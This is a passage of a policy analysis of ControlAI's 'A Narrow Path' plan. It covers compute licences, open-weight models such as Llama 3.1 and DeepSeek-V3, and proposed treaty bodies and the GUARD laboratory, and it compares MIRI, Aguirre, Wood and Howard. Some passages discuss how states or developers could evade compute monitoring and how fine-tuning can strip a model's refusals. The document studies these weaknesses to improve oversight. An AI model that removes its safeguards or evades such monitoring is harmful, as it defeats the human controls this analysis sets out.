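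Miotti would keep some research closed even after scientists learn to control AI. GUARD, the plan's proposed international research project, could release work it has proved safe, but might share some of it only with participating governments. His example was a more powerful AlphaFold, which could help someone design a pathogen.

### Which duties a developer could meet after publication

ControlAI has not written a rule on open weights, but several of the duties it proposes for licensed developers assume that the developer still controls the model.

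Security is the easiest duty to reconcile with publication. In the American version, ControlAI would let the regulator set standards for cybersecurity, physical security and protection against insiders. The companies at Seoul had also promised to protect their proprietary and unreleased weights. A developer could meet the wording of that promise by guarding its weights until release. But such a rule is meant to keep the weights away from criminals and hostile states, who can download them after publication.

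Shutdown is much harder. ControlAI describes the kill switch as a set of procedures for quickly stopping the development or deployment of an AI that has become too risky. A developer that has published its model's weights can stop only its own service, so it could not carry out an order from the regulator's board to shut down every copy.

The board could order the operators of licensed data centres to stop any copies of the model running there, and know-your-customer records would show who had rented the machines. But Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 405B that runs on one server with eight H100s. Such a server performs about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a twelfth of the threshold for a compute licence, so its owner would not need one. Anyone who wanted to keep using a forbidden model could buy such a server and run it there.

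Even for closed models, the developer or cloud provider may be slow to press the switch because a shutdown would be costly, as a reader commented under the launch post by Miotti and colleagues. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This is a sensible idea for a model on a company's servers, but it wouldn't work for an open-weight model, which has no such switch.

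Monitoring has the same problem. The American regulator would follow a model's development and deployment through the licensing process. The regulator and the developer could each keep testing their own copy of an open-weight model, and people who find faults could report them. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one. But nobody else would see what users ask their private copies to do, or be able to cut off a user who asks for help making a weapon.

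In theory, the application licence would cover modifications. Everyone who fine-tunes a licensed model to build an application would need one, including people who downloaded the weights. Honest companies would probably apply, but the regulator would have trouble finding anyone who didn't, because fine-tuning can take so little computation. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another ten million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train it originally. One server with eight H100s could do that much computation in about two hours, although the user would need a memory-saving method, such as training only a small set of added weights.

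The wording of this licence also leaves a gap for removing safeguards. A Narrow Path would have the regulator automatically approve applications that do not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests teaches it nothing new, but gives users access to dangerous knowledge it already had. The plan also calls for modified models to stay within the safety rules, but the regulator can't refuse an application on that ground if approval is automatic. The plan should treat the removal of safeguards as seriously as an increase in ability.

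A developer might try to pass these duties on to its users by contract. Meta's licence for Llama already forbids certain uses and requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission. Meta could also require users to have an application licence. It would then have grounds to sue anyone who broke this rule, but it would first have to discover the breach.

### Llama 3.1 405B

If the United States had adopted the licences before Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the operator of the data centre would have needed a compute licence, and Meta would have needed a training licence before starting the training run. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, with a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 160 times the compute threshold. The run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the training threshold.

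Meta could have met much of what the application asks for. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and it reported that in its tests the model did not help people plan chemical or biological attacks significantly more than a search engine does. The shutdown procedures would have been the difficult part if Meta had told the regulator that it intended to publish the weights.

The brief requires shutdown procedures "for AI systems that pose unacceptable levels of risk". Meta could have argued that Llama 3.1 would never pose such a risk, so it needed no way to recall the model. To accept this, the regulator would have had to be confident about every version other people might make for as long as copies exist, including versions connected to tools not yet invented. Meta's tests could not justify that confidence. In hindsight the model has done little visible harm, so a refusal would have deprived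 researchers and businesses of a useful model for a small gain in safety, but the regulator would not have known this when it had to decide.

Meta would have needed no further licence to release the weights, so a regulator that had forgotten to ask about publication in the original application would have had no later application in which to raise it. The board could still have ordered a shutdown, but only before Meta published the weights.

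A hospital that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to summarize its records would have needed an application licence and would probably have received it automatically. If the hospital had trained the model much more heavily, it might have needed a training licence as well. The brief does not specify whether to add the new computation to the original 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator did, even the smallest change would produce a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and anyone who fine-tuned the model would need the same licence as Meta. Counting only the new computation would be more sensible, but a developer could then improve a model in several steps and stay below the threshold in each.

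Meta released a smaller model with 70 billion weights at the same time. Training it took about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would not have needed a training licence.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, less than three months after *A Narrow Path* appeared. The model has 671 billion weights, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

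6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the training threshold. If an inspector wrongly used all 671 billion weights in the formula, the result would be about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. A regulator would have to know how a model works to estimate the computation from its size.

The company's hardware figures also support the estimate. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies that they ran at about 35% of their theoretical speed, which is normal.

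If China had adopted ControlAI's rules, DeepSeek would not have needed a training licence, so the regulator would have had no chance to examine a risk plan or refuse the licence. The data centre would have needed a compute licence, because its chips had a combined speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 20 times the threshold. The regulator could therefore have known that somebody was using 2,048 chips for about two months.

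People who built on DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed an application licence either, because the plan requires one only for applications that use a licensed model. In January 2025, weeks after releasing V3, DeepSeek itself published R1, a model with much better reasoning that it had made by training V3 further. R1 would have needed a training licence only if the extra training had taken another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as V3's own training, and the regulator had added the two together.

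DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it tried. The licences would therefore have restricted the weaker model but not the stronger one. The remote-worker test is meant to cover such cases, but it would not have covered V3, which could not do most of a remote worker's job. Both models would have exceeded the moratorium limit of 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control*.

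### Models that are already public

Under ControlAI's plan, a developer applies for a training licence when it is "aiming to train" a model, so Meta and DeepSeek would not have to apply for models that they finished before the law took effect. Since those models would never have had a licence, people who build on them would apparently not need an application licence. Read literally, the brief would therefore make older models such as Llama 3.1 more attractive to businesses. The board could fix this by extending the application licence to older models above 10^25 FLOP, but it would still have to find the people who use them.

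The bans are stricter and make no exception for old models. A company that deploys Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3 without a safety case would break the ban on unbounded AI, even though it needs no licence. The regulator could then order the company to delete the model.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a more permissive rule for this case. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold but let people keep running existing systems, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. For catastrophically dangerous models, the paper says, governments would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters capable of running them. Barnett and colleagues similarly write that if dangerous systems already exist, controls on training matter less and governments have to focus on how the models are used.

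ControlAI should copy the exemption. Searching for old copies would mean inspecting machines far below 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the kind of surveillance Miotti wants to avoid by acting early. The search would also achieve little while the models are not very dangerous. But the exemption would have to end at a fixed date, or companies would rush to publish whatever they had before the law took effect.

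### Whether the plan rules out open frontier weights

A Narrow Path would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would need a way to shut the model down if the risk became unacceptable. With a general-purpose model, the developer could promise this only if it kept the weights private. The licences themselves do not ban publishing weights, but they would rule out open frontier weights in practice unless the regulator accepted that a particular model could never become dangerous enough to need a shutdown.

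The regulator might allow open release of a narrow system above the threshold. A very large weather model could cross 10^25 FLOP, for example, and its developer could argue convincingly that nobody needs to be able to recall it. But the plan leaves very little room above the threshold for open release of the models that people usually mean when they argue about open weights.

A developer could publish a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP without seeking approval. The ban on unbounded AI would apply equally to these smaller models, but the regulator might not learn of one until the day of its release. By then, the regulator could punish the developer but could not recall the weights.

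*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, in which risk assessment and demonstrated safety decide how openly a developer may release a model. ControlAI could add a release licence to its scheme that works similarly. The developer would apply after testing the model and before publishing the weights, and would have to show that the model stays safe when others fine-tune it. The regulator could also allow options between full publication and a closed service, such as sharing the weights with selected laboratories or letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. If such a licence had existed and had also covered capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to seek permission for V3 while it still held the only copies.

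## The treaty and the international bodies

A national regulator can stop only the developers in its own country, so an American or British release licence would not have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing DeepSeek-V3. ControlAI therefore wants states to agree on common limits by treaty during Phase 0. Each state would enforce the limits at home, and in Phase 1 states would create international bodies to check that they all do.

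*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals of this kind that researchers have made since 2023. Proponents usually argue that no country can check compliance alone, because AI chips come from a global supply chain, and that competing states may neglect safety without an agreement. Miotti said in a Future of Life Institute interview that proliferation can also wreck an existing agreement, because a government that has limited its own developers will question whether the limits are worth keeping when it sees other countries exceed them.

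### The 2023 draft treaty

A year before the plan, Miotti co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on training AI systems above a certain amount of computation. It draws on principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, proposed in 2023 by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, since better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability.

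Scholefield and colleagues put the draft's threshold at 10^21 FLOP. One H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed would reach that in about a month, so governments would have had to monitor almost every university laboratory that trains models. ControlAI's later brief for lawmakers requires training licences starting at 10,000 times that figure, which makes a treaty much easier to police but lets developers use much more compute before they need approval.

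### The International AI Safety Commission

A Narrow Path's main international body is the International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The commission would track the computing power in each country and check that each state has a licensing system and is enforcing ControlAI's bans. States could also monitor one another, so they would not have to rely solely on the commission's findings.

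He thinks the nuclear model fits because advanced AI depends on a scarce physical resource. Uranium and plutonium are hard to get, and so are AI chips, which are expensive, fill large buildings and come from very few suppliers. One difference he sees is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person uses it or has an accident with it, while companies are building AI agents that act on their own. He would therefore plan for these agents as one plans for an adversary.

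A careful audit will reveal a theft of uranium because there is less of it left in the store. The commission could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, but not for models, because copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place.

Miotti did not explain in the interview which states would sit on the commission or how they would vote. The IAEA's 35-state board decides most matters by simple majority, and no state has a veto, but the agency cannot impose sanctions. Its board reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a response. If the commission copied this arrangement, the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, could block any penalty against themselves.

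He did not describe a court or tribunal either. Cass-Beggs and colleagues include one in their 2024 proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. A council would take the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor states, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. ControlAI's rules would need a similar mechanism because applying many of them requires judgement. Inspectors can agree on a count of chips, but two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a safety case is good enough.

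### How states would check on one another

States could start checking compliance using existing technology, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and leave other signs that outsiders can detect. Miotti expects that, under the plan's cap on each data centre's computing power, anyone who cheated would need years to train a forbidden model.

That depends on the size of the cap, for which he gave no figure. Suppose that states allow each data centre 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s, and forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, one data centre would need

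10^27 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. A government that owned ten of these data centres and managed to link them without losing speed could finish in a month. So states would have to agree on a much lower limit, or else count all of a country's data centres together.

The interviewer raised a similar problem, a run spread over a million chips in 100 data centres to conceal its size. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because the internet is much slower than the cables inside a building. He accepted that cheats might try it anyway, but they would find it hard to hide. Each of the 100 sites would have 10,000 chips, a hundred times ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence. To keep every site below the threshold, a cheat would need 10,000 sites.

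Other states can work out from a count of chips what a country could train, but not what it is training, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Miotti hopes to address this with monitoring built into the chips. Besides checking licences, such chips could measure how much computation a training run uses, and he believes they would let states see one another's AI programmes far better than they can see nuclear ones. The few companies that dominate the supply chain, such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, could add the mechanism to every new chip.

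Such chips would not be enough to verify all of ControlAI's bans. An AI that writes code for its successor may use the same chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a shop's website. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read a company's records and talk to its staff. Governments might resist this more than a count of chips because it exposes commercial and military secrets.

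When the interviewer pointed out that international law is hard to enforce, Miotti replied that the IAEA works pretty well, that the Biological Weapons Convention has banned a whole class of weapon, and that the United States, China and Russia all adopted a ban on human cloning. These examples are weaker than he suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The United States has no federal law against cloning a human. Miotti acknowledges that states sometimes cheat, and the Soviet case is a good argument for his commission because it shows what can happen when nobody verifies a treaty.

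### States that break the rules or stay out

Miotti expects a group of countries to start the system, then monitor and sanction those that do not follow it. He did not specify the sanctions or say whether a state that never signed would face the same ones as a member that cheats. Refusing to sell AI chips to the offender would be an obvious choice, but it would work badly against a country that can make its own.

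If states do not cooperate, he argues, one of them will eventually have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power to do anything could lead to nuclear war. He wants governments to try cooperation before they consider force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more explicit about force in its own draft agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would allow narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

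Sanctions give a country little reason to join if it has no frontier developers. The interviewer gave the example of Nigeria, whose government might expect its economy to grow faster outside the agreement, with no limits on the AI it can use. Miotti answered that superintelligence would endanger Nigerians along with everyone else, and that countries that join would share in the results of a joint laboratory.

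### GUARD

The laboratory is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD. Miotti compares it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. GUARD would do more advanced AI research than private companies are allowed to do, under security as strict as a national weapons programme's. It would share what it had proved safe with the countries that signed the agreement. Miotti hopes that governments will pursue their ambitions through GUARD rather than in a race in which one of them builds superintelligence, deliberately or by accident.

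The idea comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil propose giving MAGIC the sole right to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found similar laboratories in other proposals, some of which also set a higher limit that nobody may exceed.

| Proposal | Only a joint laboratory may develop | Nobody may develop |
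|---|---|---|
| Bilge's 2023 treaty | Models above 10^23 FLOP | Models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *Taking control* | Models above 10^24 FLOP | No higher limit |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Models above a "tolerable" level of risk | Models above an "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |
| *A Narrow Path* | Systems more advanced than companies may build | Superintelligence, for at least 20 years |

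The numerical limits went out of date quickly. Bilge's treaty would have barred even an international laboratory from building Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had made free to download by July 2024. ControlAI avoids this problem by defining GUARD's upper limit as superintelligence, which nobody knows how to measure.

This makes GUARD dangerous as well as useful. If states set the limit for companies so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it in their own projects. If they set it where nobody can tell whether the next model is safe, GUARD can't tell either, and strong security may not contain a system that is cleverer than its guards. GUARD would open in Phase 1, but scientists are only expected to learn how to measure intelligence in Phase 2. It should therefore have to write safety cases like everyone else, for outside reviewers, and should spend its first years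 on measurement before it trains any model larger than companies are allowed to train.

### Who would get GUARD's models

Companies would have the models that their national regulators license, and GUARD would have the most capable models in the world. Miotti would let GUARD share some of its unreleased work with member governments.

He did not say whether this could include weights. If GUARD sent a model's weights to 50 governments, there would be 50 more places to steal them from, and each government could fine-tune its copy to remove the safeguards. GUARD could instead run the model itself and answer members' requests over the internet, or share only finished results, such as the design of a drug. Either arrangement would fit the aim of non-proliferation much better, but members would depend on GUARD and could lose access in a political dispute.

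Nigeria's government might reasonably doubt that it would receive much from GUARD. The interviewer pointed out that most advances in AI can be used for harm as well as good, and Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even if scientists learned to control AI completely. The more useful a result, the more likely GUARD would be to withhold it. Nigeria would give up some freedom immediately in exchange for benefits that others would choose later, so it would want a vote on what GUARD releases.

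A joint laboratory also has trouble keeping secrets, because its staff come from countries that may not trust one another. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium. He took its centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. He later sold the technology to other countries. A scientist leaving GUARD might be able to pass on its technology with only a file or what they remember of its training methods.

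Miotti admits that AI of this kind concentrates economic and military power in whoever controls it. He presents GUARD as the remedy because it commits its members to share the benefits and prevents any one actor from monopolizing the technology. This works only if no state or small group of states can take over GUARD, which depends on how its members vote.

### Paying for GUARD

GUARD would need a large budget to stay ahead of private companies, which, according to Miotti, are investing tens of billions of dollars in superintelligence and may soon invest hundreds of billions. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. On a similar budget, GUARD would have difficulty hiring researchers or buying chips, and governments might lose interest in a laboratory with weaker models than the companies have.

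GUARD could raise more money by selling stock and subscriptions, as AI companies do. Subscriptions are compatible with non-proliferation, since customers would use the models over the internet and GUARD would keep the weights. But GUARD would have to sell only models it had proved safe, and the income would tempt it to find more of them safe. Selling stock is a worse idea, because shareholders would gain from faster releases and bigger models, and GUARD is supposed to free AI research from that kind of pressure. GUARD could instead charge member governments for access, perhaps according to the size of their economies, so that Nigeria pays less than Germany for the same service.

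### Phase 2 and the end of the limits

In Phase 2, scientists would develop a way to measure intelligence, which regulators lack, and engineers would use it to build transformative AI that stays under human control. Miotti wants them to specify what a system must and must not do and then, as far as possible, prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software. It is slow and expensive, so he would start with the core parts of a system and with simplifying assumptions, such as no internet access. Narrow AI such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, could help. The interviewer objected that inventors usually build first and understand later, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti answered that people can learn from one exploded factory but may get no second try with superintelligence. Before the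 first atomic test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they had a theory that let them calculate whether it would. This example supports seeking a theory of intelligence, but it does not show that scientists can produce one in 20 years.

Somebody would also have to decide when the limits can end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states agree on a fixed period and set up a new organization at its start. At the end of the period, this organization would specify the conditions under which AI development can safely continue. ControlAI could easily adopt this, because its plan already has a fixed period of 20 years, which would give the organization time to prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

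Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A country that left ControlAI's treaty might need less time to train a forbidden model, because it would already have its data centres and scientists who had worked at GUARD. The notice period should therefore be longer than the training would take.

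## How sympathizers and opponents judged the plan

Most people who commented on *A Narrow Path* itself already shared ControlAI's fear of superintelligence. They were readers of the launch post, the chair of the November 2024 webinar and, later, a red team that doubted whether a Chinese regulator could be independent of politics. Opponents mostly wrote about other subjects, such as licensing in general or restrictions on open weights. Their arguments are still relevant to the plan, though some fit it poorly.

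### The case for a cheaper plan

One reader of the launch post by Miotti and colleagues would have kept three of the four bans and dropped the one on AIs improving AIs. The reader thought that ban added little protection and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The reader wanted a plan with a lower safety tax (the money, speed or capability given up for safety) and more reactive policy, meaning rules that take effect once somebody has evidence of danger.

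There is a good political argument for reactive rules. California's governor vetoed even SB 1047, which would have required far less of developers than ControlAI's plan. A plan that could take every general-purpose chatbot off the market will meet far more resistance, and it can't prevent harm unless it becomes law. Reactive rules are easier to pass because people can support them without agreeing about the risk. A legislator who thinks AI is harmless expects the rule never to take effect, and so sees little downside in voting for it.

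Lawmakers would set a trigger and a response in advance. The trigger could be an actual harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the attackers could not have built without AI, but a test result would be much safer. Researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory tasks, which would require skills that a weapon-maker needs, and let only one group use the model. If that group did far better, strict licensing would begin.

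This works better for closed models than for open ones. A company can withdraw its own service if the service fails the test, but withdrawing a model comes too late once its weights are public, so open models would have to be tested before publication.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the fullest reply to people who want to wait. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They add that controls become more invasive once a dangerous model exists, and that in the meantime AI chips keep spreading and states may build secret facilities.

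That is a strong argument against triggers that wait for harm. It is weaker against triggers based on tests, because lawmakers could set the threshold well below the level of ability they fear. But tests can miss abilities, and then the rule would not take effect when it was needed. Anyone who prefers test-based triggers has to trust the tests more than ControlAI does.

One reader thought the plan's main weakness was that limits on large data centres don't stop algorithms from improving. Another agreed with almost all of the plan but wanted an extra phase for improving human intelligence.

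### A check of the introduction

Another reader of the launch post checked whether the plan's introduction backed up what it asserted, and judged that about half its claims held up. The reader went through four:

- People can already create AI that rivals humanity. The footnote cites a *Scientific American* article from March 2023 about somebody who gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim likely true but the source inadequate.
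- Companies are investing to create superintelligence and say that it is a matter of when, not if. The reader accepted this on the strength of a piece by an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI announcement of research grants.
- Superintelligence could cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The introduction gives no source.
- World leaders, scientists and AI executives have acknowledged the risk of extinction. The reader found this mostly supported.

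Another commenter disputed the second claim. The Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity, and both sources contained words such as "possibility" and "could arrive". The commenter was right, since a company can expect something without saying it is certain. By that stricter standard, only the claim about leaders and scientists is well supported.

Four claims are a small sample, and the first reader considered the writing about as careful as other AI policy advocacy. The missing source for the cost of building superintelligence matters most. A regulator has to watch only a few companies and governments if it costs tens of billions of dollars, but at ten million there are thousands of possible builders and the licences would be far harder to enforce.

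### Wood's four choices

David Wood, who had chaired the webinar, was more favourable. Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, sorts proposals by how many organizations in the world may legally develop what could become artificial superintelligence (ASI):

1. Be careful with ASI. Many organizations may pursue it, and everyone urges them to take safety more seriously.
2. Restrict ASI. Only one organization may pursue it.
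3. Pause ASI. Nobody may take specific steps that might lead to it until it is clear how to make it safe.
4. Pause all new AI. Nobody may make any basic improvement in AI capabilities until it is clear that such improvements won't lead to superintelligence.

He places *A Narrow Path* under "Pause ASI" and calls its list of Phase 0 measures as good a starting point as any he has seen.

Wood rejects the appeal to be careful because he thinks careful organizations will lose to those that cut corners, and the winner may get no chance to correct a mistake. He admits that all the other choices face two serious objections. They require global cooperation that seems impossible, for an implausibly long time, and they hold back the advanced AI that people might use against climate change, cancer or even rogue AI.

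His answer depends mainly on two beliefs he thinks governments can come to share. One is that the winner of a race to superintelligence would lose everything along with everybody else. The other is that "passive" AI, kept below that level, can deliver the major benefits they hope for. Countries that gave up some of their ambitions would get a guaranteed share of those benefits, and the agreement would have to include both the United States and China. He prefers the third choice to the fourth because, if all improvement stops, few governments will believe that today's systems can grow into a source of clean energy and better medicine.

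Supporters of a single organization argue that no pause can last, because better hardware and software will let more groups build superintelligence. They would rather have a carefully chosen team build it first. Wood replies that even a careful team could lose control of what it builds. He thinks a pause could last longer than its critics expect, because narrow AI could help with monitoring and people who understand the danger would report rogue projects. He offers no evidence that monitoring will improve faster than the means of evading it. He proposes starting with "Pause ASI", then switching to the fourth choice if the science of measuring intelligence goes badly, or to the second if it goes well.

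The plan only partly fits Wood's third choice. ControlAI would bar even GUARD from building superintelligence, but would let GUARD alone build more advanced systems than companies may. This applies Wood's second choice to systems below superintelligence, and his warning about careful teams therefore applies to GUARD too.

### Aguirre's caps and MIRI's ban

Other sympathizers wanted different limits. Aguirre defines AGI as AI whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable humans. He wants companies to instead build AI that lacks one of these properties, which can still be a very powerful tool. Regulators would sort systems into tiers. The most capable and dangerous would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed them, while weaker or more specialized ones would face lighter oversight.

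He would add hard caps on computation for running AI as well as training it. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken every precaution. Developers of more limited systems could get protection from this liability.

Aguirre makes no exemption for open weights. Meta's stated plan to develop AGI and release it openly gave him a particular reason to worry about them. His cap on running AI would be built into server chips, so it would also apply to published copies, whoever owned them. ControlAI's licences handle such copies badly. Strict liability might also discourage publication, if courts held a developer responsible for what strangers did with its weights. Neither measure would do much about a model that is dangerous even when run on a few older chips.

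Scher and colleagues go much further than ControlAI. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of ControlAI's threshold for requiring a licence. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted.

The draft also requires any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. ControlAI's compute licence starts at about 100. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in

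10^22 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds,

or 18 days. They would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cheat could thus carry out an unapproved medium-sized run on legal, unmonitored chips, but not a forbidden large one in any useful time.

Limits on computation would not be enough if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet, and propose to build up to the full agreement in stages.

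| | ControlAI | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Hard cap on computation, with stricter tiers for more dangerous systems | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | Security features in AI chips | Monitored facilities for more than 16 H100s |
| What nobody may build | Superintelligence, or any AI without a safety case | AGI or superintelligence | Any AI that takes more than 10^24 FLOP to train |
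| Open weights | No separate rule, but a shutdown duty that publication defeats | No exemption | Continued use of existing models, no training of dangerous new ones |

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 would not have needed a training licence under ControlAI's thresholds, but MIRI's limit would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10^24. Under MIRI's limit, new models trained with that much compute would be illegal whether or not the developer published them.

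Under MIRI's draft, old models could remain in use. Someone running Llama 3.1 405B on a single server with eight H100s would be below the limit of 16 and would not have to move the server to a monitored facility. The draft therefore handles weights more consistently than ControlAI's plan, since it doesn't depend on a developer being able to recall them. But it would also prevent the training of many models that have done little visible harm.

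### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known argument that licensing would itself be dangerous. He made it more than a year before ControlAI published its plan, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a reply to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and to the European Parliament's version of the AI Act.

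He starts from the idea that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen in that nobody can guarantee people will never use it to do harm. If a regulator demands such a guarantee, a company has to keep the model to itself and offer the public only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But whoever has the full model can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build better ones. This advantage will grow as AI becomes more powerful.

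Everyone who wants money or power will then try to get a full model. Large companies and governments can train their own, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million in 2023. Criminals can steal one, and ambitious people can take jobs at the AI companies or the licensing agency. Most of the public can do none of this, and Howard fears an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. The licensing agency might become the most powerful group in the world.

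Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks beforehand. Laboratories and other dangerous facilities would get better protection. He also wants powerful models to be open, because most people are not criminals and far more experts could then work on defences.

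Howard says that models are impossible to contain and that licensing will concentrate them in a few hands. Both claims can be true, despite their apparent contradiction, if leaked models reach mainly the rich and the unscrupulous. Open release would reach everyone else as well. According to *Beyond the Binary*, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, so openness does limit how far ahead the leading companies can get.

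ControlAI's defenders have a good answer to Howard about companies. The licensing he attacked would let a few firms keep building more powerful models if they met safety standards. ControlAI's bans would apply even to licensed firms, so no company could keep a superintelligence for itself. The defenders' answer is weaker for GUARD, which would have better models than anyone else, and for the national boards that could change the licensing thresholds without a new law.

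Scher and colleagues face the same objection to their own agreement. They accept that governments could abuse its monitoring but think the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming, but otherwise governments would take on the risk of abuse for very little benefit.

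Wood shares Howard's fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), his essay, warns that the owners of near-AGI systems may not share their wealth once most human labour has no economic value, even if they behaved decently during their rise. He therefore wants to restrain AI before it reaches that level.

Howard's case for regulating only use also assumes that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This assumption looks much weaker since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began in an internal test. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then his rules would have to apply inside the laboratory before release, which would bring him much closer to ControlAI's position than he intended.

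### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that plans for AI should center on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades while people remain in control, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They present this as a general worldview and do not review ControlAI's plan.

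Their argument depends on separating AI methods from the uses of AI. A better model does not change the economy until somebody has turned it into a product and people have changed how they work, and both steps take time. Electric generators were widespread for almost 40 years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

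Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. A tool from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

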